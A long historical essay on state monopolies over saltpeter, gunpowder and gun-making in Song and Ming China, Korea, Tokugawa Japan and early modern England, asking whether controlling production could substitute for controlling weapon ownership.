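# State monopolies over gunpowder, saltpeter and arms manufacture

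## How gunpowder was made and where a ruler could control it

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpeter (potassium nitrate), charcoal and sulfur that burns fast enough to drive a ball out of a barrel. Chinese workshops were making it by the eleventh century, and armies almost everywhere relied on it until chemists developed stronger propellants in the late nineteenth century. For much of that time, governments tried to control its manufacture. Some rulers claimed the saltpeter in their subjects' soil. Others ran their own powder mills and arsenals, licensed gunsmiths, or banned the export of powder and its ingredients.

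A ruler might control gunpowder because he needed it for his fleet, wanted to keep it from a neighbour, or feared his own peasants. He might issue much the same decree about saltpeter in each case, so it is easy to mistake a supply policy for disarmament. The difference matters because controlling weapons production looks like an easier alternative to controlling ownership. Officials who hold the only powder mill may not need to search every house for muskets. Since 2022, some people have hoped to control AI in a similar way through the chips used to train it, and people sometimes cite the gunpowder monopolies as a precedent. How well control over production could work depended first on the chemistry of gunpowder.

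### The recipe and its scarce part

A common recipe for gunpowder is 75 parts saltpeter, 15 parts charcoal and 10 parts sulfur by weight. The popular essay *The Gunpowder Crucible* (2026) gives the figures for saltpeter and charcoal; the sulfur figure is the remainder. Frey (2009), in *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain*, puts saltpeter at 60 to 75 percent of the powder and adds that Chinese makers often used more charcoal and sulfur, which gave more fire and less force.

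In gunpowder, charcoal is the fuel, sulfur helps the mixture catch fire, and saltpeter supplies the oxygen. Charcoal and sulfur alone burn only as fast as air can reach them, but saltpeter puts oxygen next to the fuel. According to *On the Manufacture of Gunpowder*, a handbook of the trade, the saltpeter breaks down as the powder burns, its oxygen combines with the carbon, and the heat expands the carbon dioxide and nitrogen into a large volume of gas. In a gun barrel, this gas pushes out the ball.

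Saltpeter was also the hardest of the three ingredients to get. The Medieval Gunpowder Research Group, a team of museum staff and historians, found this when they tried to produce all three at a medieval centre in Denmark. They made charcoal by the traditional method without difficulty, had slightly more trouble collecting and refining sulfur from medieval mining sites, and failed at their first attempt at saltpeter, according to the group's *Making saltpetre* (2013). English governments found charcoal and sulfur cheap and plentiful but got saltpeter from the Continent at great expense, according to *Saltpeter*, a review of David Cressy's book in Reviews in History. Sulfur could be a problem elsewhere, and early sixteenth-century Vietnam bought its supply from the Solor Islands. But the recipe takes seven or eight times as much saltpeter as sulfur, so saltpeter usually ran short first.

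A ruler could hardly ban saltpeter or gunpowder outright, because both had peaceful uses. Bleachers, tanners, soap makers and cheese makers used saltpeter, though Frey reckons they needed very little compared with the powder mills. Miners, hunters, fur traders and farmers clearing land used powder, and ships fired it in salutes. By Frey's figures, the British Empire used 906 tons of powder even in a peaceful year of the eighteenth century. Any system of control had to allow this lawful trade, which unlawful buyers could use as cover.

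### From soil to powder

Gunpowder production begins with bacteria in the soil, which turn urea, a nitrogen compound in urine, into ammonia. Other bacteria oxidise the ammonia to nitrite, and a third group oxidises the nitrite to nitrate. They need air, some moisture and earth that is not acid. Rain washes nitrates away, so they build up only under a roof or during a dry season. In his 1580 treatise on ores, Lazarus Ercker recommended the earth of disused sheep pens, the mortar of very old walls, stable floors, latrines and rubbish dumps. So in much of Europe, the raw material lay in small quantities under other people's buildings.

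People could also produce saltpeter in nitre beds, which are heaps of earth, dung, urine and lime that workers keep for a year or more so that nitrates form. Gerard Honrick, who offered the method to the English for £300 in 1561, told them to lay dry black earth at least three feet deep under cover and turn it after fourteen days, again three weeks later, and then every month.

A. R. Williams tested the principle in his basement laboratory in the 1970s, in experiments recounted by the Medieval Gunpowder Research Group. Piles of cow dung, with or without lime, produced no nitrate in a year, and urine standing alone produced none in several months. Dung, soil and urine together began to produce nitrate after about six months, and after eighteen months the piles held somewhat over 1 percent. LeConte had given Southern farmers a similar timescale during the American Civil War, warning in *Instructions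 for the Manufacture of Saltpetre* (1862) that even in the best conditions they could not make any considerable quantity in less than six or eight months.

Saltpeter took less time to produce in parts of India. In Bihar, on the Ganges plain, the monsoon soaked the ground and the dry months that followed left a crust of salts on the surface. The nuniyas, an occupational group who made saltpeter there, ploughed cattle urine into the soil from July to September and scraped up the residue in October. The trade also needed firewood, cheap labour and a navigable river, and Frey argues that Bihar was the only region with all of these. That is a strong claim, but the low price of Indian saltpeter in Europe supports at least a weaker one, that no other region could match Bihar on cost.

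Next the maker washes the nitrates out of the earth. Thomas Henshaw described the process in 1667 for a history of the Royal Society. Workers set up eight or ten tubs with taps, put straw and boards at the bottom to keep the taps clear, and filled the tubs almost to the brim with earth. They poured on cold water, waited up to ten hours and let the liquor dribble out. A second washing gave a weaker liquor, which they poured over the next batch of earth.

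None of this equipment is costly, but the work takes practice. The Medieval Gunpowder Research Group tended a bed from early 2012, leached about 400 kg of it in September 2013, and obtained about 105 g of crystals that still needed refining. The same amount of earth from Williams's best piles would have held several kilograms. The group suspected that they had left the earth too lumpy and used too little water. Their earlier bed, under a chicken coop, had produced potassium sulfate instead of nitrate after three years.

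The liquor from the tubs contains a mixture of salts, including a good deal of calcium nitrate. This is a poor substitute for saltpeter because it draws water from the air, and damp powder does not fire. The remedy is potash, the potassium carbonate in wood ash. When the liquor passes through a tub of ash, the calcium and the potassium change places:

Ca(NO₃)₂ + K₂CO₃ → 2 KNO₃ + CaCO₃

The calcium carbonate (chalk) drops out as a solid, and the potassium nitrate stays in the water. Any hearth could supply the ash. Honrick favoured the ash of fallen oak leaves because it cost nothing except labour.

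Boiling then separates the saltpeter from common salt. Boiling water holds at least three times as much saltpeter as water at room temperature, but only slightly more common salt (39 g per 100 ml, compared with 36 g). As the water boils off, common salt falls to the bottom and the workers ladle it out. When the remaining liquor cools, the saltpeter crystallises in long needles. Henshaw allowed two days and a night for the first boiling. Workers then passed the liquor through ash tubs, boiled it again, left it in cooling pans for two days, and refined the saltpeter by dissolving and crystallising it once more. The Medieval Gunpowder Research Group calculates that this process took ten or eleven days.

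Refining saltpeter meant boiling it, which took fuel, and Frey blames deforestation and high firewood prices for making refining prohibitively expensive in most parts of Europe. Refining also brought together saltpeter from scattered producers. Families boiled the crude saltpeter in their villages, but the European trading companies purified it in large works, such as the one at Chinsurah in Bengal, where the Dutch centralised their processing in the late 1650s.

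At the powder mill, workers pulverised the three ingredients and mixed them. They then ground the mixture until each particle of fuel had saltpeter beside it, a step called incorporation, and formed the damp mass into grains, which they dried. Graining, or corning, kept the ingredients from separating in transport and let flame spread quickly through the gaps between grains. Large mills were few. When civil war broke out in England in 1642, Parliament controlled the mills in London, Portsmouth and Hull, an immediate advantage according to Reviews in History. But small batches did not require a large mill, and in sixteenth-century India soldiers bought their powder from small local makers.

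The steps therefore offered officials very different chances of finding the work and stopping it.

| Step | Concentration | Visibility | Time | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming nitrates | Thin and scattered in Europe, dense in Bihar | Beds are easy to find; rich stable earth looks like any other | Six months at the least, often more than a year | Every farm has dung and urine, but a new bed needs time |
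| Leaching | Close to the earth, so equally scattered | Tubs and heaps of spent earth, easy to move | Hours for each tub | Easy, given some skill |
| Adding potash | Scattered | Low | Hours | Easy wherever people burn wood |
| Boiling and refining | Crude boiling in villages, refining in larger works | Fires for days on end, and loads of fuel | Ten or eleven days with leaching included | Pans are replaceable; fuel and experienced boilers less so |
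| Milling and graining | A few mills for an army's needs, many small makers for the rest | High for a large mill, low for a shed | Short beside the growth of nitrates | Hard in mid-war for a large mill, easy for a few kilograms |

Officials could control gunpowder most easily at the refinery, the port and the large mill, where the output of many villages came together. Control was hardest where saltpeter was dug from the soil. Cressy (2013) describes in *Saltpeter* how agents of the English Crown dug in homes, barns and even churches, and how much their neighbours hated them for it.

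A chokepoint is a stage of supply that few people hold and that others cannot quickly replace. A large mill might be a chokepoint for an army that needs tons of powder by summer, but not for a village that needs a bagful. Powder can also be stored, and before the 1760s, according to Frey, much of the powder that armies fired came from prewar stockpiles. An enemy who lost his supply of saltpeter could therefore go on fighting until his magazines ran down. Mills also recovered saltpeter from spoiled powder using water, which dissolves the saltpeter and leaves the charcoal and sulfur behind.

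### Methods of control and reasons for it

Production control regulates who may make powder or weapons, through state works, licences or a monopoly. One form of it is input control, in which the ruler controls a material or machine that the makers need, for example by claiming all saltpeter for the crown. Possession control regulates who may own the finished weapons, through bans, registers and searches. A government can have any of these without the others. It might monopolise saltpeter and still expect every householder to keep a musket for the militia.

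Those terms describe methods of control, whose purpose may be procurement or denial. Procurement is meant to secure the ruler's own supply, and denial is meant to keep supply from a foreign enemy or from subjects. An export ban aimed at a foreign enemy does nothing to disarm subjects and may leave more powder on the home market.

Procuring gunpowder can also conflict with denying it to others. South Carolina's state printer published LeConte's pamphlet when the Confederacy was short of saltpeter and wanted farmers to learn how to make it. A government worried chiefly about armed farmers would hardly have printed it. In other cases the two purposes fit together, since a ruler who buys up all the saltpeter fills his own magazines and leaves none for anyone else. It is then hard to tell his purpose from the wording of the decree, and the treatment of private makers is better evidence. An official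 who cares about procurement will usually leave a private maker in business as long as he delivers, while one who cares about denial has reason to close him down even when the army could use the powder.

To judge how far control of production did the work of possession control, one has to ask the same three questions in every country:

- Who could make powder and guns?
- Who could lawfully own them?
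- What happened to people who fought without the ruler's supply?

Laws and licences largely answer the questions about making and owning, though they record what officials wanted, which was not always what happened. Answering the question about fighting requires evidence from an actual revolt, feud or war. Rebels without official powder may have run out and given up. They may also have captured a magazine, bought from smugglers, made their own, or carried on with bows and blades. If they kept fighting in any of these ways on a large scale, the monopoly did not disarm them, even if it was complete in law.

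### What one family could supply

Some arithmetic shows what to expect. Frey cites a nineteenth-century British observer who estimated that a typical nuniya family, working for six to nine months between monsoons, could produce between 634 and 1,155 kg of crude saltpeter. Refining removed 40 to 60 percent of that. Pairing the smallest output with the heaviest loss, and the largest output with the lightest, leaves:

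634 kg × 0.40 ≈ 254 kg of refined saltpeter

1,155 kg × 0.60 = 693 kg of refined saltpeter

At three-quarters saltpeter by weight, this is enough for about 338 to 924 kg of gunpowder.

Powder charges varied with the gun, the period and the quality of the powder, so the next step uses assumed round figures of 10 g for a musket shot and 3.6 kg (about eight pounds) for a shot from a heavy siege gun.

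| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refined saltpeter | 254 kg | 693 kg |
| Gunpowder | 338 kg | 924 kg |
| Musket shots at 10 g | about 34,000 | about 92,000 |
| Siege-gun rounds at 3.6 kg | about 94 | about 257 |

Even on the low estimate, one poor household could supply 300 men with enough powder for more than 100 musket shots each, or more than 50 if the musket charge were doubled. Siege guns needed far more powder. Ten guns firing twenty rounds each would burn 720 kg in a day, which is most of what the family could provide in a very good season.

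The estimate comes from a single observer in the best saltpeter country in the world and does not apply to a European farm, where the figures are far smaller but support the same conclusion. If a nitre bed reached 1 percent saltpeter and a skilled worker recovered all of it, 750 kg of earth would yield enough for 10 kg of powder. That is 1,000 musket shots, or fewer than three rounds from the siege gun. The yield depends heavily on skill. The 105 g that the Medieval Gunpowder Research Group extracted in 2013 would have made powder for about fourteen musket shots if it had been pure.

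States needed saltpeter in far larger quantities. Britain used about 650 tons of powder a year in the Seven Years' War and, according to Reviews in History, over 1,600 tons a year by the American Revolutionary War. At the rates above, supplying the lower amount would have taken roughly 700 to 1,900 Bihar families a season, and the higher amount about 1,700 to 4,700. Supplies that large have to pass through refineries, warehouses and ships, where officials can count, tax or stop them.

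Scarcity of saltpeter therefore limited artillery, navies and long wars far more than it limited one man with a musket. A hundred musket shots took a kilogram of powder, which contained three-quarters of a kilogram of saltpeter, little enough to buy from a smuggler or hide under a floor. A ruler who held the large refineries and mills could reasonably hope to keep a rebel army from battering down his fortresses. To keep muskets out of the villages, he would probably also need other measures, such as searches, registers or control over gunsmiths.

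## China and Japan: arsenals, export bans and licensed gunsmiths, 1067 to the 1860s

The earliest known attempts to control the ingredients of gunpowder date from China's Song dynasty (960–1279). In 1067 the Song court banned private trade in saltpeter and sulfur, which left the government as the only lawful customer for anyone who made saltpeter. In 1073 the court tried to deny both ingredients to the Liao, a rival state with which it shared a tense northern border, by forbidding all subjects to sell them across that border.

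### Song workshops and the limits of a border ban

These bans did not turn saltpeter-making into a state industry. Sinvany (2015), in *The Invention of the First Gun*, describes a system in which local people extracted saltpeter privately and the government collected it as tax or tribute. He infers this partly from how Song officials managed other resources, so the detail is uncertain, but private collection suits a material that formed in the ground over wide areas. Needham (1979), in *The guns of Kaifêng-Fu*, retells the story of a Central Asian monk who travelled in 664 through what is now Shanxi, remarked that the place was full of saltpeter and asked why nobody collected it. Shanxi was a border province under the Song, and officials could not have watched all its saltpeter deposits.

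The next stage, making the powder, was much easier to supervise. The Song court built large powder works in its capital, Kaifeng, and brought artisans, carpenters and tanners there. In 1083 it sent 100,000 gunpowder arrows to one garrison and 250,000 to another. These were incendiary weapons. The gunpowder recipes in a Song military manual of 1044 are only about half saltpeter, and metal guns came later.

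The court guarded materials more closely than designs. When the militiaman Shi Pu demonstrated his fireballs and gunpowder arrows in 1002, officials had the plans printed and distributed throughout the realm. They also rewarded other inventors generously. Officials then evidently wanted more people on their own side to know how to make such weapons.

China had to import some of its sulfur. In 1084 it bought 500,000 jin, or roughly 300 tonnes, from Japan, according to work by the historian Peter Lorge that Sinvany cites. At the proportions in the manual of 1044, that much sulfur would require 925,000 to 1.43 million jin of saltpeter, about 550 to 840 tonnes. (Sinvany prints these results in liang, a unit sixteen times smaller, but the calculation only works in jin.) Some of the sulfur may have gone into medicine or storage. Even so, the order suggests that the Song army wanted powder on a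 scale that Britain reached only in the eighteenth century.

There is little evidence that the Liao used gunpowder, which might mean either that they had never taken much interest in it or that the border ban of 1073 worked. The evidence is clearer for the Jurchen, who destroyed the Liao in 1125 and founded the Jin dynasty. They besieged Kaifeng in 1126, withdrew with a ransom, and returned some months later with gunpowder bombs that captured Song artisans had made for them. They also seized 20,000 fire arrows when they took the city.

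By 1127 the Jin held northern China, including its iron and saltpeter lands. Sinvany argues that the first true gun probably appeared between then and 1234, because two rival states now had the materials to experiment. His map of saltpeter regions relies in part on Ming records from centuries later, so we can't tell from it exactly what the Song lost. The capture of the artisans is better documented. Concentrating production in a few workshops made supply easier to supervise, but it also allowed an invader to seize weapons, workers and know-how together.

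Knowledge of saltpeter also reached Arabic writers. Needham notes that an Arabic book of medicines finished about 1240 mentions it, and that Arabic writers called it "Chinese snow". By about 1280 an Arabic treatise on war described its use in gunpowder.

### Ming arsenals and the law on private guns

Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, used firearms to defeat the Mongols and his Chinese rivals, and he kept a very large army afterwards. The historian Sun (2021), in *Transferencias de tecnología militar desde la China Ming*, estimates that the army had 1.2 to 1.8 million men during his reign, about a tenth of whom carried handguns. That implies 120,000 to 180,000 handguns, all of which needed powder and replacement.

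Two agencies in the capitals made many of the Ming state's weapons between 1380 and 1488. The Junqiju, or weapons bureau, had a three-year quota of 3,000 muzzle-loading cannon, 3,000 handguns, 3,000 signal guns and 90,000 arrowheads. The Bingzhangju, a palace armoury, made many other kinds of cannon and handgun in unrecorded quantities. The Baoyuan agency, which mainly minted coins, also made some handguns. From the serial numbers on excavated weapons, historians estimate that Ming workshops made at least 160,106 handguns between 1403 and 1521. That is about 1,350 a year, while the weapons bureau's quota was 1,000 a year, so either the bureau exceeded its quota or other workshops made a good share of the guns.

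Some of those other works lay outside the capitals. Sun reports that provincial armies and local military units also made firearms, and he mentions small cannon cast in 1378 at Yongning in Sichuan, far to the southwest. The *History of the Ming* records that in 1430 the emperor told the commander at Xuanfu, on the northern frontier, to give out guns sparingly. In 1441 two frontier officers opened their own gun foundry nearby, and the emperor ordered them to stop because he feared that making guns away from the capital would let the technique leak out. Garrisons could therefore make weapons when the court found it useful, but had no standing right to.

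This control weakened as the frontier wars went on. In 1449 the Mongols captured the emperor, and by the next year half the men in some northern units had firearms. *The survival of the Chinese handgun in the late Ming, c. 1550–1644* (Noordam, 2026) describes tight central control of production early in the dynasty and a gradual spread to provincial arsenals and private hands by the sixteenth century. Sun's evidence suggests that early production was less tightly centralised than Noordam describes. The two accounts are consistent if "central control" means that the state both made and bought the guns, even when the foundry was a thousand kilometres from the palace.

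*The Great Ming Code*, finalised in 1397 and later a model for Qing law, barred civilians from making or keeping guns. Anyone who privately held armour, fire tubes, cannon or military banners received eighty strokes of the heavy stick for one item, and more for each further item. Anyone who made them received a punishment one degree heavier. The maximum for either offence was a hundred strokes and exile to a distance of 3,000 li, well over a thousand kilometres. The code allowed people to keep bows, arrows, spears, knives and crossbows.

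This rule extended restrictions on owning dangerous weapons that China had centuries before any ruler thought of controlling gunpowder. The Tang code of the seventh century punished private ownership of armour, crossbows and long spears. Ming lawmakers added firearms to the list and removed crossbows and spears, presumably because these now worried them less.

For this reason, the Ming case cannot show that a monopoly on production replaced rules on ownership. If few villagers had guns in 1420, state control of the foundries may have kept guns scarce, or the threat of a beating may have deterred people from owning them, and the record does not show which. The closest thing to a test came in the sixteenth century, when the central government lost control of production but the Code still banned ownership. Firearms then spread quickly across the empire, according to Noordam, especially in the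 southwest, where minority peoples often rebelled. This suggests but does not prove that the ownership ban was weak without control of production, because war was also spreading guns as the state armed more troops and coastal raiders brought in the harquebus, a matchlock gun of European design that was more accurate than the Chinese handgun.

Rebels did not need to make their own guns either. Li Zicheng, whose rebel army took Beijing in 1644 and ended Ming rule there, had gained men and cannon from the garrisons he defeated. A decade earlier, a mutinous officer named Kong Youde had crossed the sea with trained gunners and modern artillery to join the Manchus, who conquered China after 1644. In both cases the state's enemies acquired its weapons, as had happened at Kaifeng five centuries before.

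### Testing the export ban

The Ming Code also banned the export of weapons and military provisions. Siu (2022), in *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450*, treats this as part of a wider policy that stopped private subjects from sailing abroad. In 1387 the emperor added a ban on steel purchases by foreign envoys. The Code did not name gunpowder or saltpeter, but Korean experience shows that Chinese officials regarded gunpowder as covered.

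Korean soldiers had learned to use the firearms that the Mongols left behind, but they could not make gunpowder. In 1373 the Korean court, which was on friendly terms with the Ming, urgently needed powder to fight Japanese pirates and asked the Ming for some. The emperor agreed on condition that the Koreans sent the raw materials, to which his own technicians would add a "chemical" that was actually charcoal. According to Siu, he asked for 500,000 catties of sulfur and 100,000 of saltpeter, and Siu thinks this odd proportion was part of a ploy to hide the recipe. The two figures were probably swapped, because five parts of saltpeter to one of sulfur is ordinary gunpowder. The Chinese recipes that Siu quotes for comparison, with up to nine parts of sulfur to one of saltpeter, could not have fired a gun. The emperor's reluctance to name the charcoal is better evidence that he meant to keep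 the recipe secret.

A Korean official named Choe Musŏn bribed a visiting Chinese merchant to learn how to make gunpowder, and had mastered the process by the mid-1370s. The Korean court opened a firearms directorate in 1377 and defeated a pirate force with Korean-made weapons in 1380. In 1434, when the Koreans came to suspect that Chinese powder was better than theirs, King Sejong asked the Ming for technical help. He told his envoys to buy a sample secretly if the Ming refused. They were to avoid Beijing, which was closely watched, and try the country east of Tongzhou, about fifteen kilometres away. No record shows whether they succeeded. The king's belief that powder was for sale so near the capital suggests that the Chinese ban was poorly enforced.

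The Koreans in turn tried to keep gunpowder from the Japanese, and the record of their efforts is fuller than any from China. In 1423 the court reserved saltpeter for the government arsenal and a few offices that made glazed ornaments. Private users faced the same penalties as salt smugglers. The stated reason was military need, so the court may only have been securing its own supply. In 1426, however, it permanently closed the saltpeter works in the coastal provinces, because ministers feared that people who learned the craft there would flee to the islands and teach it. The court thus gave up powder that its own army wanted in order to keep the craft from the Japanese.

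The closure lasted less than five years. The northern inland provinces could not make enough saltpeter, so the Korean court put supply ahead of secrecy and reopened the coastal works in 1431. By the following year the three southern coastal provinces were the centre of national production. In 1435 the director of the arsenal complained that more than half the people in the counties concerned knew how to make saltpeter. The court responded by limiting the number of young men who could learn the trade and forbidding the workshops to hire casual labour, measures that Siu interprets as protection against Japanese spies and kidnappers. The court also had to repeat its ban on private use in 1433, 1443 and 1447, because craftsmen kept buying saltpeter to make fashionable glass beads.

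Sun argues that rulers across China's southwestern frontier, in Vietnam, Lanna (now northern Thailand) and Luchuan (a Tai state on the edge of Yunnan), acquired Chinese firearms from the late fourteenth century onwards and used them to expand. Neighbours who adopted fewer, such as Champa on the coast south of Vietnam, suffered as a result. Historians had long credited the Portuguese with bringing modern firearms to this region after 1511. If Sun is right, the Ming state had armed several of its neighbours a century earlier, through war and overland contact, despite the export ban in its law code.

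China had plenty of saltpeter but little readily usable sulfur, while volcanic Japan had abundant sulfur but hardly any saltpeter. This made the ban harder to maintain at sea. Far Outliers' *Ryukyu Exports to Ming China* (2025) reproduces a passage from Gregory Smits's history of the Ryukyu Islands that explains China's sulfur shortage. The island kingdom of Ryukyu, between Japan and Taiwan, sent sulfur to the Ming with every tribute mission. At the trade's peak in the 1420s and 1430s, shipments averaged 38,013 jin (about 22 tonnes) a year, enough for about 220 tonnes of gunpowder if the powder was one-tenth sulfur. The Ming could also extract sulfur from pyrite, an iron ore, and many more Chinese districts did so as the dynasty went on.

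The Ming bought the sulfur they needed through official channels and forbade the sale of saltpeter, which their neighbours lacked. Saltpeter was therefore an obvious return cargo for ships that brought sulfur to the Chinese coast. Zheng Shungong, a Chinese envoy who was in Japan from 1555 to 1557, reported that the Japanese had no saltpeter of their own and got it from Siam (now Thailand) and by illegal trade with China. *Saltpetre Trade and Warfare in Early Modern Asia* (Sun, 2015), which opens by quoting him, argues that no country in the early modern world had enough of both ingredients for its wars, so one always had to come by trade.

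Zheng was a single observer and gave no quantities, but his report fits what is known of the coast in those years. Wang Zhi, the leading Chinese smuggler of the 1540s and 1550s, dealt in saltpeter among other forbidden goods and ran his fleet from bases in western Japan. The Ming ban on private voyages did not cut such men off from their customers. Because it already made every overseas merchant a criminal, a merchant carrying silk risked little more by adding saltpeter.

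Frey dates a Ming export ban to 1515, but the policy was older. The Ming Code had banned the export of military goods by 1397, and the Song had singled out saltpeter more than three centuries before that. Siu's study ends around 1450, so it can't confirm or rule out a decree of 1515. If there was one, it probably renewed the old ban or named saltpeter specifically. Zheng's report shows that Japanese buyers were evading the ban forty years later.

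The Japanese also found other suppliers. Tokugawa Ieyasu, who had founded the shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan until 1868, wrote to the king of Siam in 1608 and 1610 to ask for guns and saltpeter, which he said he wanted "more than gold brocade". Villagers in the mountain valleys of Gokayama made saltpeter from earth that they kept under the floors of their houses, and supplied it to the lords of Kaga until the nineteenth century. China was the nearest and probably the cheapest source, so its ban must have raised the price, but it did not cut off Japan's supply. The Japanese armies that invaded Korea in 1592 had enough powder for a six-year war.

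### The sword hunt and the gunsmiths of Kunitomo

Guns of European design reached Japan in 1543, when Portuguese travellers landed on the island of Tanegashima with harquebuses. Japanese smiths copied them within a year or two. The country was in a long civil war, and lords, monasteries and villages all bought the new weapon. By the 1580s Toyotomi Hideyoshi had defeated most of his rivals and wanted to stop ordinary people from fighting.

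In 1588 Hideyoshi ordered the sword hunt. His edict forbade farmers throughout Japan to keep swords, short swords, bows, spears, guns or any other weapon. Its stated reason was that farmers with unnecessary implements would withhold their taxes and plot uprisings. Officials were to collect the weapons and send in the metal, which Hideyoshi promised to use for nails and bolts in a great statue of the Buddha, so that the former owners would benefit in the next life. The edict restricted who could own weapons, in order to keep subjects from fighting, but not who could make guns.

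Collectors seem to have been far more thorough with blades than with firearms. A surviving inventory from one district of Kaga province lists mainly swords and short swords. In *Katanagari* (2005), Fujiki Hisashi argues that the campaign was chiefly about status. Wearing a pair of swords became the privilege of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, while villagers kept large numbers of weapons at home and many hunters were allowed to keep their guns.

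The Tokugawa shogunate controlled the gunsmiths themselves. Kunitomo, a village near Lake Biwa in central Japan, had one of the most important groups of gunsmiths. Rules that the village kept in its records and dated to 1607 required the smiths to report any order from a lord. The rules also barred them from moving to another province or teaching outsiders gunsmithing or powder mixing. In return, the smiths received regular work from the shogunate and protection for their trade. Later, shogunate officials decided which outside orders they could accept.

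These rules targeted the daimyo, some 200 great lords who ruled their own domains with their own armies. A daimyo planning a revolt would need thousands of guns, and if he ordered them from Kunitomo, the shogunate would hear about it before he had them. Licensing thus gave the shogunate warning of danger as well as first call on skilled smiths. It was never a complete monopoly. Smiths in the port of Sakai, near Osaka, made guns for lords all over the country, and a number of domains had their own gunsmiths.

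Hideyoshi's sword hunt edict applied to farmers, who owned one or two guns at most, while the Kunitomo licences applied to workshops whose large customers were lords. A farmer who wanted a matchlock to shoot boar could buy an old one or go to a local smith. Nobody in the shogunate appears to have thought that controlling Kunitomo would keep guns out of the villages. When officials wanted to know how many guns the villages had, they sent people to count them.

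### Did Japan give up the gun?

The most famous account of these events is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American essayist who taught English literature. Perrin argued that Japan, which by the late sixteenth century probably had more guns than any country in Europe, deliberately gave them up and returned to the sword. He wrote with nuclear weapons in mind. He thought that if a nation had once abandoned an advanced weapon without falling into poverty or foreign rule, technical progress was not as unstoppable as people supposed.

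Perrin offered several reasons why Japan turned away from firearms. The warrior class was large and disliked a weapon with which a peasant could kill a trained swordsman. The islands were hard to invade, so the country could safely neglect its firearms. The sword signified honour and social rank, and swordsmanship was thought graceful, whereas a gunner had to crouch and fumble. Guns were also associated with foreigners and Christianity, and the shogunate came to reject both.

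Kunitomo is important to his account. He argued that the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths under its supervision, refused most orders other than its own, and then let its own orders fall to at most a few hundred guns a year by the early eighteenth century. The smiths turned to making swords and tools. On this reading, the shogunate limited guns almost entirely by controlling production, and rarely needed to have houses searched.

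Much of this is true of the arms trade in peacetime, but stocks of guns need not fall when orders do. An iron matchlock lasts for generations if the owner keeps it oiled, and an army that does not fight needs few replacements. Noordam notes that up to thirty percent of the men in some lords' armies carried harquebuses during the Korean war of the 1590s and that this continued after the war. From 1633, the shogunate's schedule of military service required a lord with an income of 100,000 koku, a measure of rice, to bring 350 guns to war but only 60 bows. Samurai schools of gunnery taught throughout the period. Japan did stop improving its guns, however. Its soldiers in 1850 still had matchlocks much like those of 1600, while European armies had adopted the flintlock and then the percussion cap.

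Historians of the Japanese countryside have done more damage to Perrin's thesis. Perrin had focused on the military use of guns, in a period without battles, and had overlooked the guns on farms. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that guns became ordinary farm equipment. Wild boar and deer could ruin a harvest in a few nights, and farmers shot them or frightened them off with blank charges. In some domains, commoners owned more guns than the lord's military did.

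Officials knew about these guns because they registered them. In 1687 the shogun Tsunayoshi ordered a survey of firearms across the country. Licensed hunters could keep theirs. Other villagers could have guns to scare animals, but often had to load them with powder and no ball, and sometimes could have them only during the season when crops were at risk. Officials confiscated guns with no permitted use. Village headmen were responsible for the numbers. Enforcement varied widely between domains and was strictest around Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital. Farmers hid some guns or failed to report them, so the registers give a minimum count.

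Tens of thousands of matchlocks in peasant hands are hard to reconcile with the claim that Japan had given up the gun, or that control of the gunsmiths had disarmed it. Perrin's defenders could fairly reply that a village matchlock used to scare boar, with a few blank charges, posed no threat to a castle. But it was a working firearm, the powder that fired a blank would also fire a ball, and lead was not hard to find.

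### How armed villages stayed quiet

Tokugawa Japan had thousands of peasant protests, some with many thousands of marchers who smashed the houses of moneylenders and officials. Protesters carried sickles, hoes and bamboo poles, and almost always left their guns at home. Fujiki describes an unspoken understanding between villagers and their rulers that neither would turn firearms on the other. Lords generally held back as well, and the shogunate expected them to seek its permission before firing on a crowd. Marchers who carried only farm tools presented themselves as loyal subjects with a grievance, and a lord might then grant part of what they asked and execute only the leaders. Bringing guns would have made them rebels and put everyone in the village at risk.

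That understanding rested on a political settlement that made it very hard to start a war. The shogunate forbade lords to fight one another and in 1615 ordered most of them to pull down all but one castle. From 1635 it required them to spend every other year in Edo and to leave their wives and heirs there permanently, effectively as hostages. Most samurai had moved from the countryside into castle towns, where they lived on stipends and could not raise a following among the farmers. Discontented villagers had no local warlord to join, although two centuries earlier almost every valley had one.

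The main exception came early, in 1637, when peasants and masterless samurai in Shimabara and Amakusa, in western Japan, rose against brutal taxation and the persecution of Christians. Fifty years after the sword hunt, they still had matchlocks, and they used them well enough to hold the ruined castle of Hara for months against an army of more than 100,000. By April 1638 they had run out of food and nearly out of powder, and the castle fell. These shortages helped defeat them, but they resulted from a blockade by land and sea. The licensing of gunsmiths had not prevented the rebels from having guns when the revolt began.

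Two centuries later, the understanding that guns were not for use against people was weakening. Oshio Heihachirō, a former police official in Osaka, rebelled during the famine of 1837 with guns and a few small cannon. He burned a large part of the city, though the authorities scattered his followers within a day. Howell finds that armed outlaws in the countryside around Edo led officials and villagers to begin seeing the gun once more as a weapon against people. Headmen who had registered guns for shooting boar now organised farmers to carry them on patrol.

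The shogunate finally fell to Chōshū, a domain in the far west of the main island that got its guns from other suppliers. From 1863, Chōshū recruited commoners to serve with samurai in mixed units. The shogunate tried to stop the domain from buying arms, so in 1865 Chōshū's agents bought several thousand modern rifles at Nagasaki through the Scottish merchant Thomas Glover, with Satsuma, a domain at the southern end of the island of Kyushu, posing as the customer. In the summer of 1866, Chōshū's troops beat a much larger force sent by the shogunate, part of which still carried matchlocks.

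## England and its neighbours: the ruler's right to dig saltpeter, 1450s to 1670s

In Europe, as in Song China, saltpeter formed in privately owned ground, and rulers needed a great deal of it once they had cannon. Papal Rome was an early example. *Strategic materials and state capacity in Renaissance Italy* (Ansani 2025) describes how demand for war materials soared there in the fifteenth century and how the authorities met it with a pragmatic mix of state control and private initiative. English monarchs later combined the two in their own way, buying powder from private contractors and commissioning men known as saltpetermen to dig for saltpeter on other people's property. The French crown also sent collectors into its subjects' barns.

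### From foreign powder to a royal contract

When Elizabeth I became queen in 1558, England imported as much as 90 percent of its saltpeter, according to Reviews in History. The Crown stored much of its foreign powder at Antwerp and needed a licence from the king of Spain to ship it home. Malden (1905) argues in *A History of Surrey* that Elizabeth's ministers wanted a home supply chiefly because they feared depending on a foreign prince.

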